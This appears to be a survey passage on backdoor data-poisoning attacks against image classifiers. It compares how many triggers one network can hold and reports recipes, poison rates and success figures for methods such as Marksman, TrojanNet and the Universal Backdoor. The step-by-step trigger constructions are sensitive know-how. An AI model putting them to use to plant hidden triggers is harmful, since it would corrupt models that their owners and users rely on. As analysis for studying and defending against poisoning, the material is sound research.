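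The attacker makes three copies of each chosen training image, hides the text in a different channel of each, and gives each copy a different label. The poison rate was 10 per cent, apparently in total, or about 3.3 per cent per trigger. The ASR on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs, was 93.04 per cent for red, 95.09 for green and 93.95 for blue. On ten classes from Tiny-ImageNet it was 93.29, 93.09 and 91.55 per cent, though single runs ranged from 83.89 to 100 per cent. Clean accuracy fell by 1.26 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.18 on Tiny-ImageNet.

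With only the red and green channels on CIFAR-10, the ASRs were 93.61 and 93.89 per cent, so adding the third target lowered them little or not at all. A fourth target would need a trigger that differs in something other than its channel, because an ordinary colour image has only three channels.

### Triggers that work only together

N-to-One, Xue and colleagues' counterpart to One-to-N, has a single target class and requires every part of the trigger to be present. In the colour-channel version, the attacker again hides text in one channel of each poisoned image, but gives all these images the same target label. No training image contains the complete trigger.

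At test time, hiding text in all three channels gave an average ASR of 90.22 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 89.53 per cent on Tiny-ImageNet. Hiding it in only one channel gave about 25 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 24 per cent on Tiny-ImageNet. Clean accuracy fell by 1.29 and 1.60 points, respectively.

A likely explanation is that each channel adds a little to the target's score. If the target needs an extra 1 to win and each channel adds 0.4, one or two channels add too little, but three add 1.2, which is enough. If the network learned each part more strongly, a single channel would be enough.

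The effect of the poison rate fits this account. Between total rates of 1 and 5 per cent, the ASR with all three channels rose from 22.78 to 98.22 per cent, but the ASR with one channel also rose, from 12.78 to 70.56 per cent. The same recipe can therefore produce parts that work only together or, with more poisoned images, several triggers that each lead to the same target. At 3 per cent, the rate chosen as a compromise, the figures were 80.56 and 39.44 per cent. (These tests used a longer hidden text than the main experiment.)

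Veldanda and colleagues' trigger combination attack uses visible patches. On CIFAR-10, their red square and yellow triangle together had an attack success rate of 99.9 per cent, with a clean accuracy of 87.71 per cent.

### Photographs hidden in other photographs

Hou and colleagues' M-to-N attack uses training images as triggers. For each of N target classes, the attacker picks M images of that class, converts them to greyscale and hides one in each photograph to be poisoned.

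The attacker trains three networks to produce the poisoned images. The first hides the grey image in a photograph while changing the photograph as little as possible. The second is trained to recover the hidden image, which forces the first to preserve it. The third is trained to distinguish altered photographs from originals, which pushes the first to make less noticeable changes. The attacker then relabels the altered photographs and replaces the originals in the training set with them.

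With five targets, the results in per cent were:

| Dataset | One trigger per target: ASR | Clean accuracy | Ten triggers per target: ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.06 | 99.44 | 95.49 | 99.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.79 | 94.44 | 99.88 | 93.94 |
| German traffic signs | 99.61 | 99.25 | 99.77 | 99.44 |

Increasing the number of triggers from 5 to 50 didn't lower the attack success rate (ASR), even though each trigger then gets a tenth as many examples. Hou and colleagues poison as little as 2 per cent of the training set across all triggers. On CIFAR-10, that would be 200 images per target, or 20 per trigger when each target has ten triggers.

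They attribute this to the content of the triggers. Ten hidden photographs of frogs share features that the network already learns from ordinary frog photographs, so it doesn't have to memorise ten unrelated patterns. This may also help it separate the targets, since a hidden frog and a hidden ship differ in the features the network uses.

On a ten-class ImageNet subset, Hou and colleagues used only one or two triggers per target, to reduce the demands on the network with larger images. With five targets and two triggers for each, the ASR was 98.80 per cent, but clean accuracy was 96.60 per cent, compared with 99.01 per cent for a clean model.

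The design sets no fixed limit on the number of triggers, but as it stands it can't target every class. Hou and colleagues hide triggers only in images from non-target classes, so if every class were a target, there would be no images left to hide triggers in. An attacker could get around this by excluding, for each trigger, only the images from that trigger's own target class.

### A separate network that reads the patch

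In Gu and colleagues' thought experiment, the attacker adds a separate patch detector, which isn't allowed when the user fixes the network's design. Tang and colleagues let the attacker change the design. Their attack, TrojanNet, attaches a small trigger-recognising network to a finished classifier without changing the classifier's weights. The attacker needs neither the training data nor poisoned images, so there is no poison rate.

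The trigger is a visible patch of 4 by 4 pixels, with 5 black pixels and 11 white ones. The arrangement of the black pixels determines the target class. There are 4,368 ways to choose 5 pixels out of 16, so the design allows at most 4,368 triggers. Using every black-and-white pattern would give 65,536, but Tang and colleagues use only a subset that rarely occurs in ordinary images.

The added network has four layers of eight units each and one output for each pattern. Tang and colleagues train it on the 4,368 patterns. They also train it on other patterns and random pieces of photographs, for which every output should be zero. Before attaching it, they delete the outputs they don't need and assign each remaining one to a target class.

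A final step merges the two networks' outputs:

`y = softmax((a * y_trojan + (1 - a) * y_original) / T)`

The weight a is 0.7 and the constant T is 0.1. When the added network recognises a patch with full confidence, it adds 0.7 to the score of that patch's target class, while the original classifier can add at most 0.3 to any class. Without a patch, the added network adds nothing, so the ranking of the classes doesn't change. Dividing by T spreads the scores out again before softmax turns them into probabilities.

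Suppose the original classifier gives a sign a probability of 0.9 for Stop and 0.1 for Speed limit, and the patch on it leads to Keep right:

| | Stop | Speed limit | No entry | Keep right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged output without the patch | 82% | 7% | 5% | 5% |
| Merged output with the patch | 1% | less than 1% | less than 1% | 98% |

Tang and colleagues made every class a target in four tasks:

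| Task | Targets | ASR | Clean accuracy before the attack | Loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | 43 | 100 | 97.0 | 0.0 |
| PubFig faces | 83 | 100 | 87.9 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet objects | 1,000 | 100 | 93.7 | 0.1 |
| YouTube faces | 1,283 | 100 | 98.2 | 0.0 |

These results come from an added network dedicated to reading the patch, so they are not evidence that an ordinary classifier could learn a thousand triggers from poisoned data. The added network receives only the 16 pixels in one fixed position, so it doesn't have to find the patch or separate it from the object. Moving the patch can disable the attack. The attacker also has to supply a model with extra units and connections, which a user could notice by comparing it with the agreed design.

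### Every class at once through poisoned data

*SFIBA* lets an attacker target every class by supplying only data, without changing the model. As Yin and colleagues point out in the paper, Marksman also covers every class but requires control of training, and the Universal Backdoor requires detailed knowledge of the victim's network.

Yin and colleagues assign each target a small square block in one colour channel. They leave a gap as wide as the block between neighbours, because training often shifts or rotates images slightly and could otherwise move one trigger into another's place. For an image of L by W pixels and blocks b pixels wide, the number of available places is:

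`3 * floor(L / 2b) * floor(W / 2b)`

The floor function rounds down, and the 3 is the number of colour channels. A CIFAR-10 image has room for four blocks 8 pixels wide in each channel, which gives 12 places for ten targets. Blocks smaller than 4 by 4 pixels didn't work reliably, so small images limit the number of triggers.

Inside the block, the attacker mixes in a faint pattern from a trigger image. Neighbouring blocks get patterns that run in different directions, horizontal in one and vertical in the next. The trigger covers a small area, like a patch, but the attacker adjusts its strength for each image until the change is hard to see.

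| Dataset | Places available | Targets | Total poison rate | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 10 | 3% | 99.72% | 93.68% |
| German traffic signs | 48 | 43 | 3% | 99.75% | 97.55% |
| ImageNet subset | 300 | 100 | 2.5% | 99.24% | 86.74% |

The ASR on the ImageNet subset was more than 12 points above clean accuracy, as one would expect if the network doesn't need to recognise the object. Clean accuracy was at most 1.54 points below a clean model's. On the traffic signs, each target had only about 27 poisoned images, yet the attack succeeded far more often than Tang and colleagues' ordinary patches did with eight targets. So having many targets doesn't by itself make poisoning fail.

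Yin and colleagues support the use of position with a mathematical argument. They show that if an invisible trigger moves to a place that doesn't overlap its old one, the probability of its target class falls below 0.5. With only two classes, the model would then no longer predict the target, but with ten, a class can have the highest probability even below 0.5, so the experiments are stronger evidence.

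Stripe direction contributes less than position and channel. When Yin and colleagues removed it and readjusted the strength, the average ASR on CIFAR-10 fell only from 99.7 to 98.4 per cent. But direction alone can separate triggers. Two triggers that differed only in direction had ASRs of 90.8 and 89.2 per cent. An attacker could use this to fit more targets into the same image, though the attack would be somewhat less reliable.

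All these poisoning attacks rely on false labels, which someone inspecting the training set might notice. *FFCBA* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids false labels with a clean-label attack that targets every class. The attacker puts each class's trigger only on images that already belong to that class. The network could classify these images correctly from the object alone, so the trigger has to be easy to associate with the class. One version of *FFCBA* produces triggers quickly, but they transfer less well to other network designs. The other trains a generator that takes the target class as input and produces triggers with strong features of that class, so they work better across designs.

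The same approach works when the training images have no labels. In *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking*, Qian, Xue and colleagues (2023) studied networks that learn features from unlabelled photographs before a final classifier is trained on a small labelled set. They tied different visible patches to rottweilers and tabby cats, then added a third for ambulances, but used these multi-target models only to test how well a defence finds the patches. In models with a single target and a total poison rate of 0.5 per cent, the ASR was 63.9 per cent for rottweiler, 61.8 for tabby cat and 9.6 for ambulance. An attacker who combined such triggers could therefore find that some targets work and others mostly fail.

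## How many triggers can one classifier hold?

An ordinary classifier can learn at least 2,000 patches from poisoned data, each leading to its own class. Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, trained a network on about three million photographs in 2,000 classes. Patches made of randomly coloured squares had an average ASR of 99.98 per cent. With 4,000 classes, the same kind of patch failed completely. But each patch had only half as many poisoned examples, so the failure doesn't show that the network was unable to learn 4,000 patches.

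Other attacks have done badly with far fewer patches, sometimes with only ten. Four things could limit the number of triggers. Each trigger may have too few poisoned examples. The patterns may look too alike for the network to tell them apart. The false labels may lower clean accuracy so much that the owner rejects the model. The network may have too few weights to store all the rules linking triggers to classes.

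The experiments vary the number of examples directly and report clean accuracy alongside ASR. They only partly test how distinct the patterns must be, by changing the kind of trigger or how it is generated. Network size has had the least attention. None of the experiments keeps adding triggers to one network, with a fixed number of examples per trigger, until it fails.

### One ordinary patch for each class

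As a baseline for Marksman, Doan and colleagues tried the obvious method, PatchMT, which uses ordinary poisoning to give every class its own patch. At test time they stamped each image with the patch of every class except its own, so a CIFAR-10 image counts nine times towards the ASR.

The table gives the results at two total poison rates, in per cent. The counts per patch assume that the poisoned images are divided equally among the patches.

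| Dataset | Patches | Total poison rate | Poisoned images per patch | ASR | Loss of clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 10 | 600 | 29.8 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10 | 500 | 48.7 | 0.7 |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 10 | about 91 | 37.6 | 3.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 10 | 50 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| MNIST | 10 | 50 | 3,000 | 99.6 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50 | 2,500 | 99.0 | 5.8 |
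| German traffic signs | 43 | 50 | about 456 | 99.3 | 5.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 50 | 250 | 95.1 | 5.2 |

With 10 per cent of the training images poisoned, the attack failed on more than half of the stamped images in every dataset. On Tiny-ImageNet it did no better than chance (0.5 per cent with 200 classes). At 50 per cent it worked almost everywhere, but half of all training images then had false labels, and clean accuracy on the three colour datasets fell enough for an owner to notice.

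That loss didn't grow with the number of patches. At the 50 per cent rate, it was 5.8 points with ten patches on CIFAR-10 and 5.2 points with 200 on Tiny-ImageNet. The share of false labels seems to matter more than the number of rules, although the datasets differ in other ways.

The number of examples can't fully explain the low ASRs. On the traffic signs, PatchMT had more than three times as many images per target as Yin and colleagues' small block triggers, which almost always worked. The block triggers are probably easier to tell apart than PatchMT's patches.

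The ASR also varied between target classes. On CIFAR-10 at the 10 per cent rate, it ranged from 36.2 to 74.4 per cent, and on MNIST from 14.9 to 62.1 per cent. Some patches may have been easier to recognise, or some classes easier to reach. Each class had only one patch, so the effects of patch and class can't be separated.

Doan and colleagues built similar baselines from reflections and from warping, again with one variant per class. At 10 per cent, reflections reached 80.2 per cent on the traffic signs but 13.7 per cent on Tiny-ImageNet, while warping reached 1.2 per cent on the traffic signs and 37.6 per cent on Tiny-ImageNet. An attacker can also mix different kinds of trigger, and *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* covers models with ten different triggers.

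### Triggers that a second network generates

Marksman replaces the fixed patches with a generator, a network that takes an image x and a target class c and produces a faint pattern g(c, x). The attacker adds this pattern to the image:

`T(c, x) = x + g(c, x)`

The pattern can change each pixel value by at most 0.05. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 13 of the 255 brightness steps. The pattern covers the whole image and differs from one image to the next, so it isn't a patch.

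The attacker trains the generator and the classifier together. At each step, the classifier trains on a batch of clean images with their true labels and a batch of triggered images with randomly chosen targets. The generator learns to produce patterns that make the current classifier predict the chosen target. Its training also favours larger changes within the limit, which spreads the pattern over the image.

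Doan and colleagues update a copy of the generator at every step but start using the new version only after each pass through the data. Otherwise, the triggers would change at every step and the classifier would have to keep relearning them.

At a total poison rate of 10 per cent, Marksman had an ASR of 100 per cent on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 99.7 per cent on the traffic signs and 99.9 per cent on Tiny-ImageNet. Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.0 point. At a poison rate of 50 per cent it fell by at most 0.7 points, so a high poison rate doesn't have to reduce clean accuracy as much as it did for PatchMT.

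An attacker must control a classifier's training to learn the generator, but that classifier needn't be the victim's. In a transfer test, Doan and colleagues trained a generator with either a version of ResNet-18, a common 18-layer convolutional network, or VGG-11, an older design. They then froze the generator, used it to poison a dataset, and trained new classifiers on that dataset from scratch.

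| Generator trained with | Victim | CIFAR-10: ASR | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | Traffic signs: ASR | Traffic signs: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | 100.0 | 93.5 | 99.9 | 98.6 |
| ResNet-18 | VGG-11 | 99.9 | 90.4 | 99.7 | 97.3 |
| VGG-11 | VGG-11 | 99.1 | 91.1 | 99.5 | 97.6 |
| VGG-11 | ResNet-18 | 99.6 | 93.9 | 99.6 | 98.7 |

An attacker could therefore train the generator on their own hardware and then only supply data. At test time, though, they must still run the generator on each image and edit the image digitally. Doan and colleagues leave physical versions, such as a sticker on a sign, to future work.

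Marksman is weak evidence about how many arbitrary rules a network can store. Doan and colleagues suspect that the generator learns something close to adversarial examples, images with small changes that make even an unpoisoned classifier err. If so, the triggers partly exploit features the classifier would have learned from clean data. Testing the same triggers on an unpoisoned classifier would show how much of the ASR depends on the poison, but Doan and colleagues don't report such a test.

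### A patch that describes its target class

Schneider and colleagues also exploit features that the network learns anyway, but they use a visible patch. Their attack, the Universal Backdoor, assigns similar-looking patches to classes that look alike.

The attacker only supplies data. Yin and colleagues describe the attack as requiring detailed knowledge of the victim's network, but Schneider and colleagues assume no access to that network. Their attacker uses a public, already trained classifier as a surrogate and makes the patches as follows:

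1. Run 25 images of each class through the surrogate and record the activations of its last hidden layer.
2. Compress each image's activations to 30 numbers with linear discriminant analysis, a method that looks for combinations of features that differ strongly between classes but little within them.
3. Average these 30 numbers over the images of each class, then average the class results to find the centre of all classes.
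4. Give each class a code of 30 bits. A bit is 1 if the class lies above the centre on that number and 0 if it doesn't.
5. Draw the code as a grid of black and white squares, each 8 by 8 pixels, and stamp it in the top left corner of the image.

The grid covers 3.8 per cent of the image. The attacker stamps each target's grid on the same number of randomly chosen training images and labels them as that target.

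An invented example with six bits shows how classes share parts of their patches:

| Class | Code |
|---|---|
| Tabby cat | 1 1 0 1 0 0 |
| Lynx | 1 1 0 1 0 1 |
| Fire engine | 0 0 1 0 1 1 |

The lynx patch shares its first five squares with the tabby patch and its last square with the fire engine patch. A network that has learned what each square stands for from those two classes has already learned most of what it needs to respond to the lynx patch. It can connect a square to a feature it already uses on clean images, and the output layer then links that combination of features to the right class.

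Poisoned images for every class help the network learn this connection. With 1,000 classes and two poisoned images per class, the training set contains only two examples of any complete patch but 2,000 of each square.

For comparison, Schneider and colleagues used patches of the same size and position, but with randomly coloured squares. They also made versions without a patch, which blend a faint colour into each of 30 rectangles covering the whole image. The table gives the ASR in per cent for a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes.

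| Poisoned images | Total poison rate | Images per class | Coded patch | Random patch | Coded blend | Random blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.16 | 2 | 80.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 5,000 | 0.39 | 5 | 95.5 | 2.1 | 74.9 | 0.1 |
| 8,000 | 0.62 | 8 | 95.7 | 100 | 92.9 | 0.1 |

With two images per class, the coded patch worked on four out of five stamped images, while the random patch did no better than chance. With eight per class, the random patch worked more often than the coded one.

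The number of examples a trigger needs also depends on how visible it is. With eight images per class, the network learned all the random patches perfectly but none of the random blends. The coded blend needed five images per class to get close to what the coded patch achieved with two.

The patch backdoors did not lower clean accuracy. A clean model classified 68.49 per cent of test images correctly, and the backdoored models scored between 68.89 and 69.43 per cent. Clean accuracy was therefore less affected by a thousand triggers here than by PatchMT's ten on CIFAR-10, where the poison rate was far higher.

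Schneider and colleagues then used larger sets of classes and a deeper network, ResNet-101. They kept the number of poisoned images at 12,000, so adding classes left fewer images for each one.

| Classes | Total poison rate | Images per class | ASR, coded patch | ASR, random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.40 | 6 | 99.73 | 99.98 |
| 4,000 | 0.22 | 3 | 91.75 | 0.03 |
| 6,000 | 0.15 | 2 | 47.31 | 0.02 |

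The two runs with two images per class come closest to isolating the effect of the number of triggers. The coded patch's ASR was 80.1 per cent with 1,000 classes and 47.31 per cent with 6,000. More triggers may have made each one harder to learn, but the larger run also used a different network, a different surrogate, and 60 passes through the data instead of 90.

An attacker who cares about one particular class can't rely on the average ASR, because it varies widely between classes. In the 1,000-class model with 2,000 poisoned images, half of the classes had an ASR of 98 per cent or more, but the lowest was 0. With 5,000 poisoned images, the median reached 100 per cent, but the attack still failed completely on at least one target class.

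### Poisoning one class helps attack another

If learning one class's patch helps a classifier learn another's, poisoning some target classes should raise the ASR on others. Schneider and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-1K by giving each of 100 classes one poisoned image and varying the number of poisoned images for the other 900.

When the other 900 classes contained little poison, the attack success rate (ASR) on the 100 classes was negligible. The ASR rose to over 70 per cent as the poison in the 900 classes increased, although the 100 classes still had only one poisoned image each. Random patches showed no such effect, because one random patch contains no information about another.

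The other classes didn't have to be numerous. The next test kept the total at 4,600 poisoned images, of which 4,500 went to the other classes:

| Other classes poisoned | Poisoned images for each | ASR on the 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 5 | 72.77 |
| 600 | 7.5 | 70.45 |
| 300 | 15 | 71.78 |
| 100 | 45 | 67.72 |

Poisoning only 100 other classes was nearly as effective as poisoning 900. A defender who checks every image with an important label, such as "stop sign", would therefore miss most of the poison that makes the attack on that label work. The four methods that Schneider and colleagues tried for repairing the trained model left most of the backdoor intact.

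*IU* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later attack with an adjustable amount of sharing. The attack starts from a 50-bit code of the same kind but turns it into a faint pattern over the whole image. It links classes whose codes differ in fewer than a set number of bits. A graph network then passes information along these links and generates a pattern for each class, so linked classes get related patterns.

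The next table gives the ASR (%) on ImageNet-1K with about eight poisoned images per class. The first column shows how close the triggered image is to the original, in decibels. A higher value means a fainter trigger.

| Closeness to the original (dB) | No links | Links below 5 bits | Links below 10 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 83.9 | 93.1 | 82.9 |
| 28 | 62.6 | 92.0 | 81.5 |
| 30 | 15.1 | 91.3 | 77.6 |
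| 32 | 1.7 | 83.4 | 72.5 |
| 34 | 1.1 | 82.0 | 72.0 |

Without links, only the stronger triggers worked. A moderate number of links kept the ASR above 80 per cent even for the faintest triggers, but too many lowered it again, which Lin and colleagues attribute to interference between triggers. This is the most direct evidence on how distinct the patterns have to be. Some resemblance between related classes helps the network learn, but too much makes their triggers hard to separate.

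On CIFAR-10, at the same total poison rate of 0.62 per cent, the ASR was only 72.0 per cent, even though each class had about 31 poisoned images. Lin and colleagues think ten classes are too few for the triggers to reinforce one another. CIFAR-10's much smaller images could also contribute to the low ASR.

Like Marksman's generator, the graph network learns by attacking a trained classifier, so its triggers may partly work as adversarial examples. They aren't patches either. Both attacks benefit from sharing, but only Schneider and colleagues show this for a visible patch.

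### How many examples does a random patch need?

A random patch contains no information about its target class, so the network has to memorise each pairing of patch and class separately. In Schneider and colleagues' runs, the attack success rate was at chance with two or three images per class and 2.1 per cent with five. It was 99.98 per cent with six, though that result came from a deeper network with 2,000 classes, and 100 per cent with eight.

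The jump is so sudden because the network learned random patches only after about 70 passes through the data, once it had begun to overfit, or memorise individual training images. Stopping training earlier leaves almost no backdoor, and the network needs more poisoned images to learn random patches sooner. It learns coded patches gradually from the start, so stopping early enough to prevent that would also leave the classifier poor at its ordinary task.

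These counts are hard to reconcile with PatchMT's result. On Tiny-ImageNet, PatchMT used 50 images for each of 200 patches and did no better than chance, while eight images for each of 1,000 random patches gave a perfect result on ImageNet-1K. Both experiments used a ResNet-18, so network size is unlikely to explain PatchMT's failure.

Patch size is one possible explanation. Schneider and colleagues' grid has 1,920 pixels, but a patch covering the same share of a 4,096-pixel Tiny-ImageNet image would have only about 157. Doan and colleagues don't give the size of their patches. If each was only a few pixels, 200 different patterns might be hard to tell apart, especially after the random cropping and rotation they applied to the training images.

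Results differ on how much trigger size matters in attacks with a single target. *SoK* (2023), a systematic comparison of trigger properties, found that trigger size affected the ASR more than the poison rate. On Tiny-ImageNet, raising the poison rate helped when the trigger covered 4 per cent of the image but made almost no difference with large triggers. In *TrojanZoo* (2020), a benchmark of backdoor attacks, trigger size seemed to have little effect, and most attacks worked about as well with a single pixel. But a network with one trigger only has to detect it, while a network with 200 also has to tell them apart, and a single pixel provides much less information for doing that.

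Training length is a less convincing explanation. Doan and colleagues trained PatchMT's network for 500 passes through the data, while Schneider and colleagues trained their ImageNet network for 90. If the stamped images stayed the same throughout, PatchMT's network trained on each patch about 25,000 times, and the ImageNet network trained on each random patch about 720 times. However, PatchMT's network had fewer weight updates overall because its dataset was smaller, about 390,000 against 900,000, and its initial step size was ten times smaller.

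PatchMT's network may also never have reached the stage of memorising random patches. Memorisation depends on the step size and how much training varies the images, as well as the number of passes. Neither group tested these explanations. Running PatchMT with 30-square grids and recording the ASR after each pass would separate the effect of the patch from that of the training.

### When two classes share a code

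On ImageNet-1K, increasing the number of poisoned images from 5,000 to 8,000 raised the coded patch's ASR only from 95.5 to 95.7 per cent. Schneider and colleagues explain that 30 bits are too few to give every class its own code. Classes that share a code also share a patch, and one patch can't reliably send the same image to two targets, however many images the attacker poisons.

Some classes get identical codes because similar classes tend to fall on the same side of the centre for all 30 numbers. The same similarity makes the attack efficient. A shortage of possible codes is not the cause, since 30 bits allow over a billion, and 1,000 codes drawn at random would almost certainly all differ.

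If shared codes caused the whole 4.3-point shortfall, and only pairs of classes shared them, each pair would lose half of its combined success, so about 86 of the 1,000 classes would be affected. One class in a pair could reach 100 per cent while the other stayed at 0, which would fit the targets on which the attack failed completely.

The same 30 bits gave 99.73 per cent with 2,000 classes, which complicates this explanation. For the larger datasets, Schneider and colleagues used a different surrogate, CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. CLIP's features may separate the classes better, or the 2,000 classes may be easier to separate. The researchers don't report how many codes coincided in either case.

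Lin and colleagues varied the length of the code in their own attack at a total poison rate of 0.62 per cent. The ASR was 83.81 per cent with 40 bits, 92.70 with 50 and 95.29 with 60. They too attribute the lower ASR with shorter codes to classes that end up with the same code. But a shorter code also brings more pairs of classes within the fixed linking distance, so some of the loss may come from too much sharing between classes with different codes.

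When the trigger is a patch, a longer code needs more squares, so either the patch must be larger or the squares smaller. Schneider and colleagues expect a longer code to require more poisoned images too. Random patches avoid these problems because two of them are very unlikely to match, but they need more examples at the start.

### Does a larger network hold more triggers?

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) present a theory that links the number of triggers to what they call memorisation capacity. The theory covers two-class classifiers and considers inputs that never occur in natural data, such as images with a patch. Memorisation capacity is the largest number of separate groups of these inputs that a classifier can label however the attacker likes while still labelling all natural data correctly. An attacker can plant k patch backdoors at once if the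 capacity is at least k, and backdoors of the kind they define are impossible if it is zero.

A linear classifier, which adds up weighted pixel values and picks a class by the sign of the total, shows where spare capacity comes from. Suppose k pixels are dark in every natural image. The attacker can use each of them as a trigger:

`score = s + B * (t_1 * u_1 + ... + t_k * u_k)`

Here s is the score of the natural image, u_i is the brightness of spare pixel i, and t_i is +1 or −1, depending on the class the attacker wants. On a natural image all the u values are zero, so the score doesn't change. If the attacker lights up pixel i, and B is large enough to outweigh any natural score, the classifier outputs the class given by t_i.

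More generally, Manoj and Blum show that a linear classifier has room for at least d − s triggers if natural inputs vary in only s of d possible directions. (Here s is a number of directions, not the score above.) The capacity comes from the classifier's ability to represent more than the natural data require, so even a large classifier may have no room for triggers if its training data are equally varied. The capacity is zero for some linear classifiers whose data fill the whole input space.

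The capacity provably can't exceed the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. For deep networks with millions of weights, this limit is usually too high to be useful in practice.

The theory also covers the number of poisoned examples. The following amount per trigger, multiplied by a constant, is enough:

`(V + log(k / δ)) / ε`

V is the VC dimension, k the number of triggers, ε the share of stamped inputs on which the attack may fail, and δ the accepted risk that the whole attack fails. Going from 10 triggers to 1,000 adds only about 4.6 to the expression in brackets, so in this theory each trigger needs hardly any more examples when the classifier holds many triggers. The theory requires a certain number of poisoned images rather than a certain share of the dataset, which is consistent with Schneider and colleagues' success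 at poison rates below 1 per cent.

But the formula gives a number of images that is sure to be enough, not the minimum needed. With a deep network's V, that number would be far larger than the six or eight images that sufficed in practice. The theory also has only two classes, so it covers many triggers but not many target classes.

Few studies measure how network size affects the number of triggers a classifier can hold. In *SoK*, networks with more weights were more vulnerable to backdoors, but the comparison measured how well an attack works, not how many triggers fit. Schneider and colleagues used two sizes of network, but on different datasets, so their results can't isolate the effect of size.

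Lin and colleagues come closest, with 1,000 invisible triggers in three networks trained on ImageNet-1K. ResNet-50 has roughly twice as many weights as ResNet-18. The vision transformer (ViT) instead divides the image into tiles and learns which to combine. The figures are attack success rates (ASRs) in per cent.

| Total poison rate | Images per class | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
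| 0.16 | 2 | 72.0 | 79.35 | 5.10 |
| 0.39 | 5 | 85.8 | 90.66 | 57.72 |
| 0.62 | 8 | 93.8 | 93.75 | 75.37 |

The larger ResNet did better with two or five images per class but had no advantage with eight. The extra weights seem to help the network learn from few examples. For ResNet-18 at the highest rate, Lin and colleagues also report values of 91.3 and 92.70 per cent in other tests, so differences of two or three points mean little. Every model had the same 1,000 triggers, so the comparison doesn't show whether the larger one could hold more triggers.

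The ViT result doesn't isolate the effect of model size, because the ViT differs in design from the ResNets and the triggers came from attacking a ResNet-18. Lin and colleagues attribute the ViT's lower ASR to the different features the two designs use. The ViT was also the least accurate on clean images, at about 61 per cent, compared with roughly 70 for ResNet-18 and 75 for ResNet-50.

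## When do triggers disturb, overwrite or activate one another?

A classifier that can learn thousands of trigger patches can still confuse two of them, or stop responding to one after further training. Whether this happens depends on how similar the triggers look, whether the network learns them together or one after another, and whether they share a target class.

*Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* studies these effects by putting ten triggers into one model, and describes three outcomes. Triggers coexist if each one keeps working. A later trigger overwrites an earlier one if training on it removes the earlier one's effect. In cross-activation, a trigger sets off a backdoor that belongs to a different trigger.

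### The ten-trigger experiments

Three of the ten triggers are fixed patches: a single pixel (OnePixel), a checkerboard (BadNets) and a patch with optimised pixels (Trojan). A fourth, Adv, is an adversarially altered version of the BadNets checkerboard. Dynamic, the input-aware attack, generates a new pattern for each image. The other five, which aren't patches, are a blended pattern (Blend), a faint wave (SIG), a smooth pattern (Smooth), a photo filter (Nash) and an image warp (WaNet).

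The researchers poisoned the data in three ways. In parallel poisoning, each trigger goes on its own group of training images, and the network learns all ten together. In sequential poisoning, the network trains on one trigger for ten epochs and then moves to the next. In hybrid poisoning, the attacker blends several triggers into the same image.

The parallel poisoning experiments used three labelling rules: all-to-one, all-to-all with the usual next-class rule, and random targets. The CIFAR-10 experiments used two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2, and two vision transformers pretrained on other images, ViT-Small and ViT-Base. The study also used 26,000 photographs from 20 ImageNet classes.

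The formula for random targets gives each poisoned image the label Random({1, ..., K}), without making clear whether the label is drawn once per trigger or again for every image. Each trigger must have had one fixed target, because the reported ASR averages 86.4 per cent. If the label were drawn again for every image, the model could not predict it from the image, and the ASR with ten classes would be about 10 per cent. If the researchers drew the ten targets independently, they would get about 6.5 different classes on average, so some triggers probably shared a target.

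### Ten triggers can coexist

The table gives the average ASR of the ten triggers on CIFAR-10, in per cent, across the four networks.

| Total poison rate | Images per trigger | All-to-one | All-to-all | Random targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 98.5 | 88.0 | 86.4 |
| 1 | 50 | 82.9 | 38.4 | 65.7 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 64.0 | 15.4 | 41.2 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 33.3 | 3.0 | 23.3 |

With one target class and a total poison rate of 10 per cent, the ten triggers worked as well together as they did alone. ResNet-18 models with a single trigger had an average ASR of 97.96 per cent and a clean accuracy of 93.11 per cent. The model with all ten triggers had an ASR of 97.95 per cent and a clean accuracy of 92.88 per cent, although each trigger had only a tenth as many poisoned images.

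This is an easy test, however, because if the network mistakes one trigger for another, the image still gets the intended label and the ASR doesn't drop. The all-to-all test has the same weakness, because all ten triggers follow the same next-class rule.

The all-to-all test does show whether extra triggers make the shift itself less reliable. An ordinary all-to-all attack rarely does better than the network's clean accuracy, so the gap between the two figures is the most that interference could have cost. These are the results at a total poison rate of 10 per cent:

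| Network | Clean accuracy | ASR, BadNets | ASR, Trojan | ASR, OnePixel | Mean ASR of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 90.7 | 86.0 | 85.4 | 76.4 | 78.5 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 93.0 | 92.8 | 91.4 | 86.2 | 85.9 |
| ViT-Small | 98.3 | 98.2 | 97.6 | 86.8 | 93.8 |
| ViT-Base | 98.5 | 98.0 | 98.4 | 83.6 | 93.6 |

In three of the four networks, the BadNets patch came within one percentage point of clean accuracy despite the nine other triggers. The single-pixel trigger did worse in all four networks, but it also gives them much less to detect.

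The drop to 3.0 per cent at the lowest poison rate, 0.2 per cent, is not evidence of interference either. At that rate, each trigger has only ten poisoned images, or about one for each of its ten class pairs. The researchers also attribute the low figure to weak triggers rather than overwriting, since nearly all ten triggers failed.

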